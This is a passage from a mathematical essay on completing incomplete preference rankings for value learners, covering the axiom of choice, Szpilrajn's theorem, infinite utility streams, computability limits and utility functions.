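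Abul Naga and Papi's later work takes a different approach to learning. *Measuring indecisiveness* (2024) still uses the set of extensions, but to compare how decisive people are. In *A procedural model of decreasing indecisiveness* (2025, *Oxford Economic Papers*), the person's ranking at time t is a semiorder, so they prefer x to y only when the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than a threshold σ(t). The threshold falls over time, which reflects the idea that people struggle to choose between similar options but improve with familiarity.

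If the underlying utilities stay fixed, they determine the path. The person learns to rank the pairs with the largest differences in utility first, and ends up ranking all outcomes by utility. The gaps are then missing data about preferences the person already has.

However, a semiorder cannot represent the person's ranking of the seven posts. Since r₁ is incomparable with both t₁ and t₄, its utility would have to be within σ(t) of each, so the utilities of t₁ and t₄ could differ by at most 2σ(t). But three strict preferences separate t₁ from t₄, which requires a difference of more than 3σ(t). The 2025 model is therefore better suited to a person who has trouble telling similar options apart than to one who cannot weigh teaching against research.

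## How much of the axiom of choice is needed?

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, but Szpilrajn's theorem is weaker. Set theorists have worked out which principles weaker than the axiom of choice imply the theorem and which do not. Their proofs also show what kind of ranking cannot be completed without some form of choice.

### Choosing with and without a rule

The axiom of choice guarantees that every collection of non-empty sets has a choice function, which picks one member from each set. Ernst Zermelo formulated the axiom in 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered.

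Some collections have a choice function without the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives the example of pairs of real numbers, where the rule "take the smaller number" covers every pair. No such rule is obvious for pairs of arbitrary sets of real numbers. Bertrand Russell illustrated the difference with infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. "Take the left shoe" works for every pair of shoes, but the two socks in a pair are alike, so no rule picks one sock from every pair.

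We can choose one sock from each of finitely many pairs by going through the pairs in turn. With infinitely many pairs we would never finish, so we use the axiom of choice to assume that a set with one sock from each pair exists.

In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel showed that the gap exists. He worked in a version of set theory with atoms, which are objects that have no members but differ from the empty set. His atoms come in infinitely many pairs, and an allowed rearrangement swaps the two atoms within some of the pairs. Fraenkel's model keeps only sets with a finite support, which is a finite list of atoms such that any allowed rearrangement that leaves those atoms in place also leaves the set unchanged. The set's members, their members and so on must have finite supports too.

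Suppose this model contained a choice function f for the pairs. The support of f is finite, so it contains neither atom of some pair {c, d}. Swapping c and d while fixing every other atom leaves f and the pair unchanged, so it must also leave unchanged the atom that f assigns to the pair. But the swap moves both atoms. So the model has no choice function for the pairs, although the other axioms of set theory with atoms hold in it.

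Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms without choice, excludes atoms, but Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that it still does not guarantee a choice function, even for a countable collection of pairs of sets of real numbers. Kurt Gödel had already shown that adding the axiom of choice to ZF creates no new contradiction, so ZF neither proves nor refutes the axiom.

### From the axiom of choice down to finite sets

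This table lists five principles from strongest to weakest.

| Principle | Statement |
|---|---|
| Axiom of choice | Every collection of non-empty sets has a choice function. |
| Boolean prime ideal theorem | Every Boolean algebra has a prime ideal. |
| Order-extension principle | Every partial order has a linear extension. |
| Ordering principle | Every set has a total order. |
| Choice from finite sets | Every collection of non-empty finite sets has a choice function. |

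We can think of a Boolean algebra as a collection of statements closed under "and", "or" and "not", in which equivalent statements count as one and "true" differs from "false". A prime ideal is a set of statements that we can consistently call false while calling all the others true. It contains exactly one of each statement and its negation, anything that implies a statement in it, and "x or y" whenever it contains both x and y.

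The order-extension principle is another name for Szpilrajn's theorem. *Logical compactness and constraint satisfaction problems* (Rorabaugh, Tardif and Wehlau, 2016) explains that each of the four principles below the axiom of choice follows from the one above it but does not imply it. None of the five is provable in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

The axiom of choice implies the prime ideal theorem. The proof applies Zorn's lemma to the ideals that don't contain the statement "true". The converse is false, as James Halpern and Azriel Lévy proved in *The Boolean prime ideal theorem does not imply the axiom of choice* (1971). Repický's *A proof of the independence of the Axiom of Choice* (2015) gives a newer proof that needs only an elementary case of the combinatorial theorem behind the original.

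The order-extension principle implies the ordering principle, because any linear extension of the empty ranking, in which no two distinct outcomes are comparable, is a total order of the whole set. The converse fails, since even if every set has a total order, some partial order may have no linear extension. Adrian Mathias showed this in 1974, as *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (Li, 2026) notes.

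The ordering principle implies choice from finite sets because it gives a total order on the set containing all their members. Every non-empty finite set has a lowest member in that order, so we can choose the lowest member of each. For example, suppose a person has no preferences among the socks in infinitely many pairs. A linear extension of their preferences ranks one sock in each pair below the other, so we can choose the lower one from every pair. The argument doesn't work for infinite sets because they may have no lowest member. The positive real numbers, for instance, have none in their usual order. Hans Läuchli proved in 1964 that choice from finite sets does not imply the ordering principle.

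In Fraenkel's model, the empty ranking of the atoms has no linear extension, because such an extension would supply the missing choice function. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore needs some form of choice.

### Why the prime ideal theorem is enough

The compactness theorem for propositional logic applies to any set of finitely long statements, even an infinite set. If the statements in every finite subset can all be true together, then so can all the statements in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Axiom of Choice* credits Leon Henkin with proving in 1954 that compactness is equivalent to the prime ideal theorem. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer, 2020) uses compactness to derive Szpilrajn's theorem from the finite case.

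For any two distinct outcomes x and y, let G(x, y) stand for "x ranks above y". We require:

1. G(x, y), whenever the person strictly prefers x to y;
2. G(x, y) or G(y, x), for every two distinct outcomes;
3. not both G(x, y) and G(y, x), for every two distinct outcomes;
4. if G(x, y) and G(y, z), then G(x, z), for every three distinct outcomes.

Assigning true or false to every G(x, y) so that all these requirements are met is the same as specifying a linear extension of the person's ranking.

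Any finite set of the requirements involves only finitely many outcomes. If the outcomes are the possible numbers of weekly working hours from 0 to 60, ten requirements involve at most 30 of them. The removal algorithm finds a linear extension of the person's ranking of those outcomes, and this extension meets the chosen requirements. So the requirements in any finite set can all be met at the same time. By compactness, the same is true of the full set of requirements, which gives a linear extension of the whole ranking.

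A prime ideal gives a single solution to all the requirements. The solutions to the finite problems can't simply be combined, because one may put x above y and another y above x. The proof uses the Boolean algebra of all statements built from the G(x, y), where two statements count as the same element if finitely many of the requirements imply that they are equivalent. Each requirement is then the same element as "true". "True" and "false" are still different elements, because every finite set of requirements has a solution. Given a prime ideal of this algebra, count the statements in it as false and all others as true. These truth values are consistent, and "true" is never in the ideal, so every requirement holds.

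The proof also suggests why compactness doesn't yield the full axiom of choice. The axiom is equivalent to the statement that every set has a well-ordering, which is an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a lowest member. This condition can't be split into requirements of finite length, because the requirement for an infinite subset would have to list infinitely many candidates for its lowest member.

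### Why linear extensions are not enough for prime ideals

*The independence of the Prime Ideal Theorem from the Order-Extension Principle* (Felgner and Truss, 1999) proves that the order-extension principle does not imply the prime ideal theorem. We can see the difficulty by trying to build a prime ideal from a linear extension.

A Boolean algebra has a natural partial order, in which x is below y if x implies y. Rorabaugh and colleagues extend this order to a linear one and mark a statement false if it is below its own negation in the linear order. They use this rule to show how much follows from the order-extension principle. The rule marks exactly one of x and not-x false. It also marks a statement false if it implies another statement marked false. If x implies y and y is below not-y, then x is below not-x, because not-y implies not-x.

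But the rule can fail for "or". Suppose exactly one of p, q and r is true. A linear extension may have the following order, from lowest to highest:

false, p, q, r, "p or q", "p or r", "q or r", true.

The negation of p is "q or r", which is higher than p, so the rule marks p false. It marks q and r false for the same reason. All three are then marked false, although one of them must be true.

In this small algebra we can fix the problem by picking one of the three to be true. Felgner and Truss built a permutation model, the kind Fraenkel introduced, in which no such fix is possible. They indexed its atoms by a countable Boolean algebra that contains a copy of every finite one. If two finite parts of this algebra have the same structure, some symmetry of the whole algebra carries one onto the other. They also gave the algebra a "generic" linear extension, which, roughly, has no pattern beyond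 what the algebra forces.

We can prove by contradiction that this algebra has no prime ideal in the model. If it had one, the ideal would have a finite support. Consider the most specific statement built from the support that lies outside the ideal. Because the linear extension is generic, we can split this statement into three mutually exclusive parts so that symmetries fixing the support carry each part onto the others. These symmetries also fix the ideal, so it contains all three parts or none of them. But exactly one part must lie outside a prime ideal, which is a contradiction.

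Felgner and Truss also had to prove that every partial order in the model still has a linear extension. They first demonstrated their technique on an older model by Andrzej Mostowski, in which the atoms have a total order.

A designer might want a completion with further properties, such as never ranking a job lower because one of its features improves. If these properties can be expressed as finite requirements, and every finite subset of all the requirements can be satisfied together, then compactness gives a completion with those properties. The order-extension principle alone guarantees only that some linear extension exists.

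### Completions that need no axiom

The removal algorithm completes any ranking of a finite set without the axiom, and the insertion algorithm does the same for a set that comes with a list of its elements.

Outcomes that have finite descriptions can always be listed, with shorter descriptions before longer ones and those of the same length in alphabetical order. Because a finite alphabet gives only finitely many strings of each length, every description has a finite position in the list. An outcome with several descriptions takes the position of the earliest. A computer stores each outcome as a finite string, so completing a person's preferences over the outcomes a learner can store never requires the axiom of choice, whatever the preferences are and even if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The list guarantees that a completion exists, but a computer may still be unable to compute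 it.

Some sets without a list also have a completion given by a rule. Suppose each job is a vector of real numbers, such as salary, days of leave and hours worked from home. The person prefers one job to another only if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. The learner can use a lexicographic order, which ranks the jobs by salary, breaks ties by days of leave, and breaks any remaining ties by hours worked from home. If the person prefers job x to job y, then x is higher on the first number where they differ, so the lexicographic order also puts x above y. It is therefore a linear extension of the person's ranking.

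The same lexicographic order can contradict a different ranking of the same vectors. If the person would give up €1 of salary for ten more days of leave, putting salary first reverses that preference. The ordering principle guarantees only that the outcomes have some total order, while the order-extension principle guarantees one that extends the person's ranking.

### What changes if ties are allowed

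A value learner may not need to break every tie. If a completion is allowed to contain new ties, completing the empty ranking no longer requires any choice, because the learner can tie all the outcomes. This works even for Fraenkel's pairs of atoms.

Allowing ties also helps whenever every non-empty set of outcomes contains one with nothing in that set below it. Outcomes with nothing below them get height 0, and every other outcome gets the smallest height greater than those of all the outcomes below it. In an infinite ranking, the heights may go past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals, which continue the counting. If x ≻ y, then x is higher than y, so ranking by height gives a completion. The learner makes no choices, because all outcomes at the same height tie. If the original ranking has ties, the learner first groups the tied outcomes.

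Among the four teaching posts and three research posts, t₁ and r₁ have height 0, t₂ and r₂ have height 1, t₃ and r₃ have height 2, and t₄ has height 3. So t₄ ranks above r₃ only because the teaching posts have more salary steps. A fourth, better-paid research post would tie with t₄. The rule needs no form of the axiom of choice, but it does not reflect anything the person thinks about teaching and research.

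The condition for ranking by height is closely related to the absence of infinite descent, meaning that no sequence of outcomes gets worse forever. If a set had no lowest outcome, we could pick one outcome from it, then a worse one, and so on forever. These picks require the principle of dependent choices, a weak form of the axiom of choice that allows an endless sequence of picks in which each may depend on the last. If we know only that there is no infinite descent, we need this principle to be sure that every outcome has a height.

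Completing every partial order requires some choice even if ties are allowed. Suppose every partial order had a completion with ties allowed, and every set had a total order (the ordering principle). We could then complete any partial order and break the new ties using a total order of the set, which would give a linear extension. The order-extension principle would therefore hold. But Mathias proved that the ordering principle can hold while the order-extension principle fails, and in that case some partial order has no completion even with ties.

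Fraenkel's method shows what such a partial order can look like. The outcomes are atoms arranged in infinitely many chains, each endless in both directions, such as …, c₋₁, c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where a higher index means a better outcome. Outcomes in different chains are incomparable. Any rearrangement of the atoms that preserves this ranking is allowed, including shifting one chain along itself and exchanging two chains.

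Suppose the resulting model contained a completion. Its support is finite, so we can find two chains, C and D, neither of which contains an outcome in the support.

- Exchange cₙ with dₙ for every n. This leaves the completion unchanged. If c₀ were above d₀, then d₀ would also be above c₀, which is impossible. The reverse order fails in the same way, so c₀ and d₀ tie.
- Shift D up by one step and leave everything else in place. The completion is again unchanged, and the tie between c₀ and d₀ becomes a tie between c₀ and d₁. So d₀ and d₁ tie, which contradicts d₁ ≻ d₀.

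The model therefore has no completion of this ranking, with or without ties. We cannot rank outcomes by height, because the chains have no lowest outcomes and we have no other way to align them. If we could pick one outcome from each chain as its zero point, we could tie all the zero points, then all the outcomes one step above them, and so on. A total order of the chains would also work, since we could put higher chains entirely above lower ones. With finitely many chains, we can do either without the axiom. If the steps were salaries in a common currency, the learner could tie equally paid jobs, and this rule would work even for infinitely many chains.

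According to the mathematician Eric Schechter, applied mathematics does not seem to need the full axiom of choice, and a weaker principle such as dependent choice would generally be enough. But dependent choice isn't enough to complete every ranking. We can show this by changing the model to have uncountably many chains and countable supports instead of finite ones. Dependent choice then holds in the model, because countably many countable supports combine into one countable support. Any completion would still leave two chains outside its support, so the same exchange and shift show that the model contains no completion.

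The ordering principle (every set can be totally ordered) and dependent choice together don't imply the full axiom of choice. Holy and Schilhan (2025), in *The Ordering Principle and Higher Dependent Choice*, proved this even for a stronger form of dependent choice that allows uncountably long sequences of picks. David Pincus had claimed this result earlier, but Holy and Schilhan report that current experts could not verify his argument.

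The axiom of choice implies that the endless chains have a completion, but it does not determine which one. Shifting one chain against the others gives a different alignment that fits the person's preferences equally well. Similarly, the one-pair step can put either member of an incomparable pair x and y above the other, so a learner cannot use the axiom to decide between them. It needs some other reason, such as more evidence about the person or a rule supplied by the designer.

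## Can a completion be written down or computed?

A completion can exist even though nobody can describe it, and one that can be described can still be impossible to compute. Economists ran into the first problem when they tried to rank infinite futures. The second can arise even for a simple list of outcomes, if the learner discovers the person's preferences one at a time.

### Ranking infinite futures

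An infinite utility stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) gives one welfare number for each generation, forever. Two principles for ranking streams are widely accepted:

- **Strong Pareto.** If no generation is worse off in x than in y, and at least one is better off, then x is better.
- **Finite anonymity.** Exchanging the welfare levels of finitely many generations makes no difference, so (1, 0, 0, …) ties with (0, 1, 0, …).

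Finite anonymity rules out giving later generations less weight, a practice Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The same mathematics applies to one perfectly patient person, who does not care about the order in which payoffs arrive.

Together the principles give a preorder. We have x ≽ y when we can rearrange finitely many entries of x so that every generation is at least as well off as in y. This preorder leaves the following pair unranked:

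- (1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- (0, 1, 0, 1, …)

A finite rearrangement changes only finitely many positions, so from some point on, the odd generations are still better off in one stream and the even generations in the other.

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) lists several explicit rules that go further. Under the overtaking rule, x is better than y if the total for x eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. In the alternating pair the lead goes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so this rule does not rank the streams. Comparing long-run averages does not rank them either, since both averages are ½. The third rule multiplies the welfare of generation n by δⁿ and ranks x above y if x has the higher sum for every δ close enough to 1. As stated, this rule violates finite anonymity, because it puts (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …). We can fix this by requiring the gap between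 the sums to stay above some positive number as δ approaches 1. For the alternating pair the gap approaches ½, so the revised rule ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) higher.

All of these rules leave some pairs unranked. Suppose x gives 1 to generation 1, 0 to generations 2–10, 1 to generations 11–100, 0 to generations 101–1,000, and so on, while y does the opposite. Then x is ahead by 82 after 100 generations and behind by 818 after 1,000, and the lead keeps switching between them by ever larger margins.

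Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. He applied an extension theorem of Szpilrajn's type to the preorder above. A completion keeps every tie and strict preference in that preorder, so it satisfies both principles.

In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) constructs more specific completions from a free ultrafilter, which divides the sets of whole numbers into large and small ones. Finite sets are small, exactly one of each set and its complement is large, any set containing a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. A stream x counts as at least as good as a stream y if x's total utility over the first n generations is at least as high as y's for a large set of values of n.

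In the alternating pair, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has the higher total when n is odd, and the totals are equal when n is even. So that stream is better if the set of odd numbers is large, and the two streams tie if the set of even numbers is large. Free ultrafilters of both kinds exist by the Boolean prime ideal theorem, but standard set theory without choice cannot prove that they exist.

### Why no explicit completion is available

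Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, conjectured that nobody can describe such a completion without the axiom of choice or something like it. They stated this for weak Pareto, which requires x to be better than y if every generation is better off in x.

Zame's confirmation uses measurability. We can generate a stream of zeros and ones by flipping a fair coin for each generation. Roughly, a set of streams is measurable if it has a well-defined probability under this process. The sets used in ordinary analysis are all measurable, but the axiom of choice implies that non-measurable sets exist.

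Suppose a completion satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and the set of pairs (x, y) with x ≽ y is measurable. Let X and Y be two streams generated by independent coin flips.

1. By symmetry, X ≻ Y and Y ≻ X have the same probability.
2. Rearranging finitely many generations never changes which stream is better. By a theorem called the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, X ≻ Y must then have probability 0 or 1.
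3. X ≻ Y and Y ≻ X cannot both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. The streams therefore tie with probability 1.
4. Let X′ be X with generation 1's level reversed. X′ is also a series of fair coin flips, so it ties with Y with probability 1 too. X and X′ must then tie with each other. But they differ only in generation 1, so strong Pareto ranks one above the other, which is a contradiction.

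So any such completion is non-measurable. Zame combines this with two models of set theory that Robert Solovay built in 1970. In one, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice hold and every set of real numbers is measurable, so no completion exists. In the other, the full axiom of choice holds, so completions exist, but every set of real numbers that a formula can define is measurable, even if the formula refers to particular real numbers and ordinals. Therefore, nobody can prove from the standard axioms, even with choice, that a given formula defines a completion.

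A formula could define a completion even if we can't prove that it does. Gödel showed that the axiom of choice creates no new contradiction by using a universe of sets in which a formula well-orders all the streams. In that universe, Petri's method, which compares outcomes by the first test on which they differ, gives a definable completion. But the standard axioms do not determine whether that universe contains every stream.

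Zame also claimed that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity, complete or not, leaves almost all pairs without a strict preference. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction by Greinecker and Nielsen with the same title as Zame's paper, gives a counterexample. They group each stream with its finite rearrangements and apply Szpilrajn's theorem to the groups. Two random streams have probability zero of being finite rearrangements of each other, so the resulting completion strictly ranks almost every pair. Zame's results on non-measurability and definability still hold, because their proofs use the claim only for measurable rankings, for which it is true.

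We can see this for the explicit rules by comparing two coin-flip streams, X and Y. Their long-run averages are both ½ with probability 1. Under the overtaking rule, the lead is a random walk, which changes sign forever. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* discusses a utilitarian rule that compares two streams only if, from some date on, no generation is worse off in one than in the other. The essay notes that the pairs this rule can compare also have probability zero. Each generation in X has a three-quarters chance of doing at least as well as its counterpart in Y, so the chance that every generation after a given date does so is zero.

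### A proof from Ramsey theory

Lauwers found a different proof for streams of zeros and ones. It needs only infinite Pareto, under which x is at least as good as y if no generation is worse off in x, and strictly better if infinitely many are also better off.

If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The corresponding statement can fail if we colour every infinite set of whole numbers instead. The collection of red sets is non-Ramsey if every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that no non-Ramsey collection exists in the Solovay model where every set of real numbers is measurable.

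Lauwers uses a completion to define a colouring. Take an infinite set S with members n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …. The stream S₁ gives 1 to the generations from n₁ up to but not including n₂, from n₃ up to n₄, and so on. The stream S₂ gives 1 to those from n₂ up to n₃, from n₄ up to n₅, and so on. If S contains all the positive whole numbers, these are the two alternating streams. Colour S red if S₂ is strictly better and blue otherwise. Every S then contains an infinite subset of the opposite colour:

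- **S₂ is better.** Remove n₁. The old S₂ becomes the first stream, and the old S₁ without its first block becomes the second. The first stream is now better, so the subset is blue.
- **S₁ is better.** Removing n₁ again swaps the streams, but the lost block might matter. Removing n₄, n₅ and so on, up to a large enough n₂ᵢ₊₁, transfers enough generations to the new second stream to make up for the loss. By finite anonymity it does not matter which generations these are, so the second stream is better and the subset is red.
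- **The streams tie.** Remove n₃, n₄, n₇, n₈ and so on. This transfers infinitely many generations from the first stream to the second, so the second is better and the subset is red.

### How far the conditions can be weakened

Under weak Pareto, the answer depends on which welfare levels are possible. If the only levels are 0 and 1, we can rank the stream of all ones above all other streams and treat those as tied. If the levels are 0, ε, 2ε and so on, Lauwers ranks streams by their worst-off generation. This rule fails when levels can be any number from 0 to 1. Every generation is better off in (1, ½, ⅓, …) than in (0, 0, 0, …), but the first stream has no worst-off generation because its levels approach 0 without reaching it.

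Dubey (2011), in *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order*, showed that an explicit ranking is possible exactly when no subset of the levels is ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. The numbers from 0 to 1 contain such a subset, for example …, ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, ….

Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) showed in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* that a completion also yields a set without the Baire property, a topological counterpart of measurability. A set has this property if it differs from an open set only by a topologically negligible set. They also proved that the existence of non-measurable and non-Ramsey sets does not guarantee a completion, so completing the ranking requires more of the axiom of choice than either kind of set does.

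Every result in this table assumes finite anonymity.

| Result | Welfare levels | x must be better if no generation is worse off and … | A completion yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | all numbers from 0 to 1 | every generation is better off | a non-measurable set |
| Zame | 0 and 1 | at least one is better off | a non-measurable set |
| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | infinitely many are better off | a non-Ramsey set |
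| Dubey | any set with a part ordered like the integers | every generation is better off | a non-Ramsey set |
| Dubey and Laguzzi | 0 and 1 | infinitely many are better off | a set without the Baire property |

*On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) weakened the Pareto condition further. The weaker condition requires a strict preference only if the share of the first n generations that are better off does not shrink to zero as n grows. A completion still yields a non-Ramsey set.

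An explicit ranking becomes possible if that share has to approach one and there are only finitely many welfare levels. We can rank streams by the lower limit, as n grows, of the average welfare of the first n generations. An improvement for nearly all generations raises this limit by at least the smallest gap between levels. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) proves that no numerical ranking of this kind exists with infinitely many levels. If the levels are the natural numbers, a completion again yields a non-Ramsey collection.

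### Preferences a program can decide

Suppose the outcomes come in a list and a program can decide, for any two of them, whether the person weakly prefers one to the other. The insertion algorithm then computes a completion, because it fixes the order of any two outcomes after finitely many steps.

Marcone and Volpi (2026), in *Reverse mathematics and dimension of posets*, prove a version of this result in RCA₀, the usual starting system for reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. RCA₀ deals only with countable sets and, as Frittaion explains in *Reverse Mathematics and partial orders*, roughly corresponds to computable mathematics.

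A program can also list linear extensions that together record which pairs a partial order leaves incomparable. For each incomparable pair x and y, it uses the one-pair step to put y above x and completes the result, then does the same with x above y. Two outcomes are incomparable in the original order exactly when two of the listed extensions rank them in opposite orders.

This list may be infinite even when a few linear extensions would be enough, and sometimes no program can compute those few. For every k ≥ 3, Marcone and Volpi construct a partial order that a program can decide and that some set of k linear extensions recovers exactly, but no program can compute such a set.

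### Preferences revealed over time

If a learner hears about preferences one by one and is never told that a pair is unranked, there may be no computable completion.

For each program n, let a(n) and b(n) be two outcomes, and run the program with its own number n as input.

- If it halts with output 0, the person prefers a(n) to b(n).
- If it halts with output 1, the person prefers b(n) to a(n).
- Otherwise the person has no preference between them.

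The person ranks no other pairs. The learner can eventually discover every preference by running the first program for one step, the first two for two steps, and so on. But it can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever halt.

Suppose some program computed a completion. We could use it to write a program D that takes a number n and outputs 1 if the completion puts a(n) strictly above b(n), and 0 otherwise. D always halts. Let d be D's own number, and run D on d.

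- If D outputs 1, the completion has a(d) above b(d). But the output 1 means that the person prefers b(d) to a(d).
- If D outputs 0, the completion does not have a(d) above b(d). But the output 0 means that the person prefers a(d) to b(d).

Either way, the completion contradicts the person's preferences, so no program can compute a completion. The set of programs that output 0 and the set of programs that output 1 are computably inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can answer "yes" for every member of one set and "no" for every member of the other.

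The same problem arises even if the learner can check every direct judgement. Add an outcome c(n, s) for each program n and each number of steps s. If program n halts at exactly step s with output 0, the person judges a(n) better than c(n, s) and c(n, s) better than b(n). If the output is 1, the person judges b(n) better than c(n, s) and c(n, s) better than a(n). The learner can check any of these judgements by running program n for s steps. But the ranking of a(n) and b(n) follows only by transitivity, and the learner does not know how large s must be to find it. The insertion algorithm needs the transitive closure of the judgements, which no program can compute in this example.

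*Reverse mathematics and the equivalence of definitions for well and better quasi-orders* (Cholak, Marcone and Solomon, 2004) proves the corresponding theorem in reverse mathematics. Over RCA₀, the statement that every relation without cycles extends to a partial order is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path.

Suppose all the pairs of outcomes are put in a list. We can then build a tree in which each path of length k is a way of ordering the first k pairs that does not contradict itself or the first k reports. Any finite number of consistent reports has a linear extension, so the tree is infinite. An infinite path through it is a linear extension of all the preferences. A program can build the tree, but it may be unable to follow an infinite path, because a branch can continue for a long time before a report ends it.

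Completing each finite part separately does not help. Suppose the judgements contain no cycles, and a program can check them and tell whether two outcomes are the same. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity and Finite Linear Extendability*, used the proof assistant Coq to verify that one program can then compute a linear extension for any finite set of outcomes. But its answers for different sets may disagree. Given only a(n) and b(n), the program has no judgement to apply and may put b(n) on top. If the set also includes the right c(n, s), it may have to put a(n) on top.

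A learner that can revise its answers does better, because it can reach a completion in the limit. It keeps applying the insertion algorithm to the transitive closure of the reports received so far. For any finite set of outcomes, the relevant reports all arrive eventually, and the order of those outcomes then stops changing. In general, though, the learner can't tell when a particular comparison has become final.

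Revising comparisons can also help a learner preserve other features of a ranking. Call a ranking computably well founded if no program can list an endless sequence of outcomes, each worse than the one before. *Linearisations and the Ershov hierarchy* describes earlier work showing that some computable partial orders have this property while none of their computable linear extensions do. Joseph Rosenstein proved that a computable partial order with this property always has a linear extension that keeps it, if the program computing the extension may revise each comparison finitely many times.

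### Which learners these limits affect

Neither limit affects a learner with finitely many outcomes, because the removal algorithm gives it a finite list that anyone can write down.

A completion can also be written down explicitly when there are infinitely many outcomes, each with a finite description. But it may not be computable if the learner has to infer comparisons from an endless series of reports.

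A designer might want an AI to act on idealised values that rank all infinite futures and treat all generations equally. The designer can prove that such a ranking exists, but the results of Zame and Lauwers imply that the designer cannot specify one that provably works.

If we consider only futures that a program can generate, we can write down a completion explicitly, because programs can be listed. But the ranking is still not computable. For each program n, consider a stream with a 1 in position s if the program halts at step s, and zeros everywhere else. By strong Pareto, this stream is better than the stream of all zeros exactly when program n halts. A learner that could always decide whether one stream was strictly better than another would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

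Discounting avoids part of this difficulty. Multiplying the welfare of generation n by δⁿ, for some fixed δ between 0 and 1, and adding up the results gives the learner an explicit complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto. When welfare levels lie between 0 and 1, the generations after the first N contribute at most δᴺ⁺¹/(1 − δ), so the learner can detect any difference in value by looking far enough ahead, though it still can't always detect a tie. Discounting violates finite anonymity, however, because it ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …).

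Under strong Pareto and finite anonymity, looking at finitely many generations is never enough to tell which of two such streams is better. Suppose stream A gives 1 to each of the first million generations and stream B gives them 0. B is still better if it gives 1 to every later generation and A gives them all 0.

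## Does a complete ordering yield a utility function?

Completing a ranking settles every comparison but does not assign utilities to the outcomes. If the set of outcomes is countable, meaning we can list them, every completion has a utility function. On larger sets, some completions have none, even some simple completions. If the outcomes include lotteries, the utilities must also reflect how the person weighs chances, which a ranking of the prizes alone does not determine.

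### Numbers for a list of outcomes

A function u represents a total preorder if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite or countable list of outcomes, Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* assigns the numbers one at a time. An outcome that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other outcome gets a number between those of its nearest neighbours among the earlier outcomes, or a number above or below all the earlier ones if it has a neighbour on only one side. The earlier numbers never have to change, because there is always another real number between any two.

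Suppose the completion ranks the five jobs d, c, b, a, e from best to worst, and we assign them numbers in the order c, e, b, a, d. We can give c the number 0 and e the number −1. Then b gets −½, halfway between c and e, a gets −¾, halfway between b and e, and d gets 1 because it ranks above the rest. The gap between d and c is four times the gap between b and a, but only because of the order in which we numbered the jobs. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a preference relation records how a person ranks the alternatives, not how strongly they feel about them.

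The outcomes a computer can store form a list, so every completion of a ranking of them has a utility function.

### A complete ranking with no utility function

Now suppose each job has a salary score s and a leave score l, and both can be any real number from 0 to 1, so the jobs fill the unit square. The lexicographic order ranks them by salary and uses leave only to break ties. Dean's proof that such an order has no utility function works as follows.

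Suppose a utility function u represented this ordering. For each salary s, the job (s, 1) is better than (s, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). If t is a higher salary than s, then (t, 0) is better than (s, 1), so the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. Each interval contains a rational number, and because the intervals do not overlap, these rational numbers are all different. But there are uncountably many salaries and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

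If the scores have only two decimal places, u(s, l) = 101s + l represents the ordering. An increase of 0.01 in the salary score adds 1.01 to u, which is more than leave can add. With three decimal places the multiplier has to exceed 1,000, and if the scores can be any real numbers, no multiplier is large enough.

A total preorder has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense subset. This is Gérard Debreu's condition, in the form that *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) calls the classical result. A subset D is order-dense if, whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≽ d ≽ y. The lexicographic order fails the condition because any job ranked between (s, 1) and (s, 0) must have salary s, so D would need a separate member for every salary.

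To see why the condition is sufficient, list the members of D as d₁, d₂, d₃, and so on. Let u(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n with x ≽ dₙ, plus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n with x ≻ dₙ. A better outcome never loses a term. If x ≻ y, some dₙ lies between them, and x gains at least one term that y lacks:

- If x ≻ dₙ, then x has the second term for dₙ. Since dₙ ≽ y, y does not.
- If x ~ dₙ, then x has the first term for dₙ. Since dₙ ≻ y, y does not.

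A ranking can fail Debreu's condition and still be easy to use. For example, someone can compare two jobs by salary and use leave only to break ties. Mandler therefore proposes measuring a preference's simplicity by how concisely a set of yes-or-no criteria can represent it.

### Completing a ranking with two criteria

Suppose the person says only that more salary and more leave are both good. One job is then at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as high on both scores, which is called a Pareto comparison. The jobs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) are incomparable.

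The two lexicographic orders both complete this ranking. Putting salary first favours (0.6, 0.2), and putting leave first favours (0.2, 0.6). A weighted sum

u(s, l) = ws + (1 − w)l, with 0 < w < 1,

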